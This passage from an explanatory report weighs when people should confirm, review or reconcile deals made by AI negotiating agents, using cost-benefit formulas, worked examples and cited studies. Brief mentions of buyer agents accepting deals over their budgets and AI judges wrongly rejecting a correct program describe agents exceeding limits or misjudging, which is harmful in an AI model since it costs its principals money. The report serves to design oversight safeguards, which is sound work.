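0.12 + *φ* × √(0.40 × 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.70)

With Kohli's average, that comes to about 21%, halfway between independence and the worst case. The least and most similar pairs of models in the test would give 16% and 26%. These figures are only a guide, because comparing sentences differs from checking a deal.

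Several models can still be useful if Ben treats any disagreement as an alarm instead of taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. But false alarms also add up. If two independent checks each stop 5% of good deals, together they stop nearly 10%.

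A check that uses different evidence is more promising. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven AI judges read computer programs and decided whether they were correct. The panel's majority was right 82.44% of the time, while running about a fifth of the available tests gave the right answer 87.60% of the time. In one case, four of the seven judges rejected a correct program that passed the test, and one of them supported its verdict with a mistaken derivation.

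The comparison favours the tests, because Shu used the full set of the same tests to decide which programs were correct. Shu's controls don't show that independence caused the improvement either. But the result supports pairing a reader with ordinary code. For the van, it is better to pair Ben with code that checks the number of dogs in the record against the number he typed at the start than with a second agent that rereads the conversation.

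A company can measure how much its own checks overlap by planting 100 known errors in test deals. If one check misses 40, the other misses 30, and the checks are independent, about 12 errors should get past both. If 28 do, the weaker check catches only 2 errors that the stronger one misses, so running both adds little.

### A rule for asking both people

Confirmation is worthwhile if the loss it prevents is greater, on average, than what it costs:

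*p* × *c* × *L* > *T* + *q* × *V*

- *p* is the chance that the deal contains a failure that a reader could see.
- *c* is the chance that the two people catch it.
- *L* is the loss they avoid by catching it.
- *T* is the value of the time both people spend.
- *q* is the chance that the deal lapses while they wait for an answer.
- *V* is what the deal is worth to the two sides together, beyond what each gives up.

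The left side is the average saving. A failure occurs in a share *p* of deals, people catch a share *c* of those failures, and each catch saves *L*. The right side is the time people spend on every deal plus the average value of the deals that lapse.

The table applies the rule to a second-hand book, Ben's van and a shop's order for 1,500 chairs at $12 each. Every input is an assumption. For all three deals, *p* is 2%, *c* is 60% and *q* is 5%, and a failure costs the full price. Each person spends one minute on the book or the van, with their time valued at $20 an hour, and 15 minutes on the chairs, with their time valued at $60 an hour.

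| | $12 book | $420 van | $18,000 of chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss avoided | 0.02 × 0.60 × $12 = $0.14 | 0.02 × 0.60 × $420 = $5.04 | 0.02 × 0.60 × $18,000 = $216 |
| Time for both people | $0.67 | $0.67 | $30 |
| Average loss from lapsed deals | 0.05 × $3 = $0.15 | 0.05 × $40 = $2 | 0.05 × $1,000 = $50 |
| Total cost | $0.82 | $2.67 | $80 |
| Ask both people? | No | Yes | Yes |

The 5% chance of lapsing matches the earlier example with a one-day deadline. The 60% chance of catching a failure is near the middle of the results for the four approval screens that Hossain and colleagues tested.

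The 2% is harder to support, because failure rates vary so much. Zhu and colleagues found that buyer agents accepted deals over their budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, depending on the model. None did so when the budget was at or above the retail price. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, an agent entered a price per unit as the total payment in only four deals across 9,840 simulated negotiations, all with the same older model.

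A company should therefore estimate *p* from its own deals, counting only the failures that its automatic safeguards let through. If limits and a good form cut *p* from 2% to 1%, the benefit of confirming the van deal falls to $2.52 and no longer covers the $2.67 cost. Confirming the book deal would be worth its cost only if *p* exceeded 11%, and replacing an agent that fails that often matters more than having someone approve its purchases.

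### What changes the answer

#### Less careful readers

If people catch fewer failures, asking them costs the same but saves less.

| Chance of catching a failure | $12 book (cost $0.82) | $420 van (cost $2.67) | $18,000 of chairs (cost $80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.14 | $5.04 | $216 |
| 30% | $0.07 | $2.52 | $108 |
| 20% | $0.05 | $1.68 | $72 |

Confirmation is not worthwhile for the van if *c* is below 32%, or for the chairs if it is below 22%. For the book, confirmation would save only $0.24 even if readers were perfect.

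Turan assumed that approval fatigue lowers *c* as requests accumulate. If so, asking Ben about a book costs more than 82 cents, because it also makes him less attentive when his agent asks about a van. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) proposes giving an agent a budget of interruptions and deducting more from it for questions whose answers are unlikely to be useful. A company could similarly decide how many deals its staff can check properly in a day, and have them check those where the benefit of checking exceeds the cost by the most.

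#### Deals that nobody can reverse

The calculations above assume that a failure costs the whole price, but the loss is often smaller if someone can undo the deal. Under the van record, Ben can cancel before collection for $210. If he would discover any failure in time to cancel, confirmation saves him at most $210, and its average benefit is $2.52, slightly less than confirmation costs. If he would find out about the dog only when he arrives at the van, he can no longer cancel, and the full $420 is the better figure.

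The same applies to large deals. If the chair supplier accepts returns for a 10% fee, a mistake costs $1,800 instead of $18,000. Confirmation then costs $80 but saves only $21.60 on average. Confirmation is worthwhile again if a mistake would cost more than about $6,700, for example because the shop needs the chairs for an opening on Saturday.

If a deal can't be reversed, the loss may also be much greater than the price. Suppose Ana's agent sells a box of old books for $12, and one of them is a first edition worth $300. With *L* at $300, the average benefit of asking is $3.60, well above the 82 cents it costs. Under the rule, asking is worthwhile for any $12 deal in which a failure could cost more than $68.

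*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a simpler policy in which irreversible actions, including purchases, "always warrant approval". That is a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know what a mistake would cost. But for each $12 book, approval would cost 82 cents and save 14. The guide's advice to look more closely at actions that are new to the agent fits the rule better, because *p* is probably higher for the first deal with a seller.

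#### Costs that are easy to overlook

The deadline matters as much as the reading. With the reply times assumed earlier for Ana and Ben, a one-hour deadline makes 36% of deals lapse. This raises the cost of confirming the van to $15.07 and the chairs to $390, so asking for confirmation would do more harm than good in both cases. A one-day deadline avoids this, unless the van would go to someone else in the meantime.

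An interruption also takes longer than the answer. The formal model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) has separate penalties for interrupting a person, the time they need to answer and each period of delay. The one minute in the van example covers only the answer. If the interruption takes Ana and Ben another four minutes each, the total rises to $5.33, which is more than the $5.04 benefit.

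The rule also doesn't account for good deals that people refuse by mistake. If Ana and Ben wrongly refuse 6% of good hires and can't revive them, they lose another $2.40 on average, and the benefit of confirming disappears. This is a strong reason to let the agents renegotiate after a refusal instead of ending the deal.

Finally, the rule adds both people's gains and losses together, so Ana might spend a minute on a confirmation that mostly protects Ben. If only one principal has anything to check, as with the shop's identical tents, the software should ask only that person to confirm. This halves the time spent confirming and makes a lapse less likely.

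### Checking before the end

So far, Ana and Ben check the deal once, after their agents have finished. Checking earlier could save work if an agent goes wrong at the start. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, CHI 2026) presents a model that calculates when a user should check an agent's progress. The model is based on a study of eight people who supervised agents through tasks such as booking a trip. Participants usually checked whether the result was right, looked back through the steps to find any error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there.

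The model treats a task as a sequence of steps, each with its own chance of success, and assumes that one error makes everything after it wrong. A late check risks a long search and a lot of repeated work, while frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong. For each possible next check, the model adds up:

- the time to confirm the result so far
- the chance of an error at each step since the last check, multiplied by the time to find it, correct it and redo the later steps
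- the expected time for the rest of the task

The model works backwards from the last step and chooses the checks that minimise the total. In a five-step example, the first two steps each had a 70% chance of success and the other three had 85% or 90%. The model's schedule included checks after the second, third and fifth steps, but not after the fourth.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents as they filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. They finished in 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks, 13.54% faster than the 265 seconds they took with a single check. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

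The time saved depended on where the error occurred. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Every task in this comparison contained a planted error, so the checks would save less time with a more reliable agent and could even slow people down. In a separate simulation of a 16-step task, the model's schedule had checks after nearly every step if each step had at most a 70% chance of success, but only one check, at the end, if the chance was 99%.

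An agent that gets 98% of its deals right is closer to the reliable end of that range, which favours a single check just before the deal becomes binding. But the model was built for one person and one agent, and a deal between two people differs in several ways.

**Redoing work.** Mistakes are harder to undo in a deal than in a task such as image editing, where an agent can start again from the step that went wrong. Ben's agent can't erase an offer that Ana's agent has already received, and the van may be sold before Ben corrects a mistake. If the offer was binding, he may not be able to withdraw it.

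The model includes the time a user spends checking, but not the risk that a second person won't answer. With two principals, every intermediate check that needs both of them is another chance for the deal to lapse. A pause can also give one side time to look for a better offer while the other waits.

The two people in a deal may disagree about what counts as an error, whereas Zhou and colleagues assume a clear difference between a right result and a wrong one. Ben may think $420 is too much while Ana is happy with it, so correcting the price for one of them makes the deal worse for the other.

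Zhou and colleagues' model minimises only time. They leave financial loss and irreversible harm to future work, and suggest requiring checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is estimated to be.

In the model, a user who checks always recognises a wrong result, but participants in the study of eight people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

Ben's agent can avoid most of these problems with an early check. Before contacting anyone, it shows him the form filled in with what it believes he wants, and he can correct "Dogs: 0" at once. Only Ben has to answer, no deal can lapse, and Ana's agent learns nothing about his position. The early check would also catch the kind of error for which intermediate checks saved the most time.

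### Recommended safeguards for the three deals

| Safeguard | $12 book | $420 van | $18,000 of chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | A weekly cap and a list of permitted goods | Ben's limits on price, pets, return time and cancellation fee; Ana's lowest price and free dates | The buyer's current authority and budget; the supplier's lowest price and stock |
| Signed record | The marketplace's standard form | A form with exact hours and a total price | A detailed form, including quality, delivery and returns |
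| Confirmation | None | Ana and Ben, with a day to answer | One authorised person at each company, with a day to answer |
| Reconciliation | Automatic, before payment | Automatic, after signing, before payment and at collection | Automatic, after signing, then order, delivery and invoice before payment |
| Clearance period | One day, with a daily list of purchases and sales | None | One working day, with a second reader at each company |

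#### The $12 book

A $12 book is typical of the goods in Anthropic's Project Deal, where that was the median price. Interrupting both people for each deal costs more than it saves, but a daily list costs much less. If each person spends a minute reviewing ten deals, their combined time costs about $0.07 per deal. Deals go through unless someone objects, so none lapse because a person didn't reply. The list is worth reading if people catch at least 28% of the failures. For example, a buyer could notice that they already own the book.

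The seller has to keep each book for a day, which matters little unless another buyer is waiting. The weekly cap limits the damage if nobody reads the list. Ben can set it once for all small purchases, so it takes negligible time per book.

#### The $420 van

Here the choice between confirmation and a clearance period is close. With the original assumptions, confirmation gains $5.04 − $2.67 = $2.37 per hire. A clearance period avoids the average loss of $2 from lapsed hires, so it gains $5.04 − $0.67 = $4.37 per hire if both people read the notice. It is better than confirmation only if they read more than about 54% of the notices.

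Ana and Ben might well read more than that. Confirmation is still worth requiring because if Ana's silence counted as approval, a van with bad brakes could go out, and an accident could cost far more than $420. Also adding a clearance period would keep the van off the market for another day so the same two people could reread the same record. Ben can look for a cheaper van before he says yes.

Limits should cover Ana's lowest price as well as Ben's spending. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a weak model buying from a strong one paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer would have, while a weak model selling to a strong one earned 7% to 14% less. For this van, that would cost Ben about $5 to $9 and Ana about $29 to $59. If those results carry over, Ana's limit is more important than Ben's, and confirmation is a poor substitute for it because every term on her screen would look correct.

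#### The $18,000 order

Confirmation gains $136 on average, and a clearance period alone would be better only if people read more than 73% of the notices. The person who confirms should check the signed record against the shop's original request, including the type of chair and the delivery date, before reading anything the agent has written about the deal.

A second reader can then review the deal during the clearance period. Suppose the first reader misses 40% of failures and the second misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, the combined miss rate falls from 40% to 12%, which saves 0.02 × 0.28 × $18,000 = $100.80 on average. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible, the rate falls only to 30%, which saves $36 on average. Even then, the second reading saves slightly more than the $30 it costs for fifteen minutes of one person's time at each company.

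The second reader should be someone who didn't write the agent's instructions and hasn't seen the first reader's verdict. If the first reader checks the terms against the request, the second could call the supplier on a known number and ask whether it has the chairs and stands by the offer. The call provides evidence from outside the record and the agents' conversation, so it can expose an unauthorised counterparty that the shop's own documents would never reveal.
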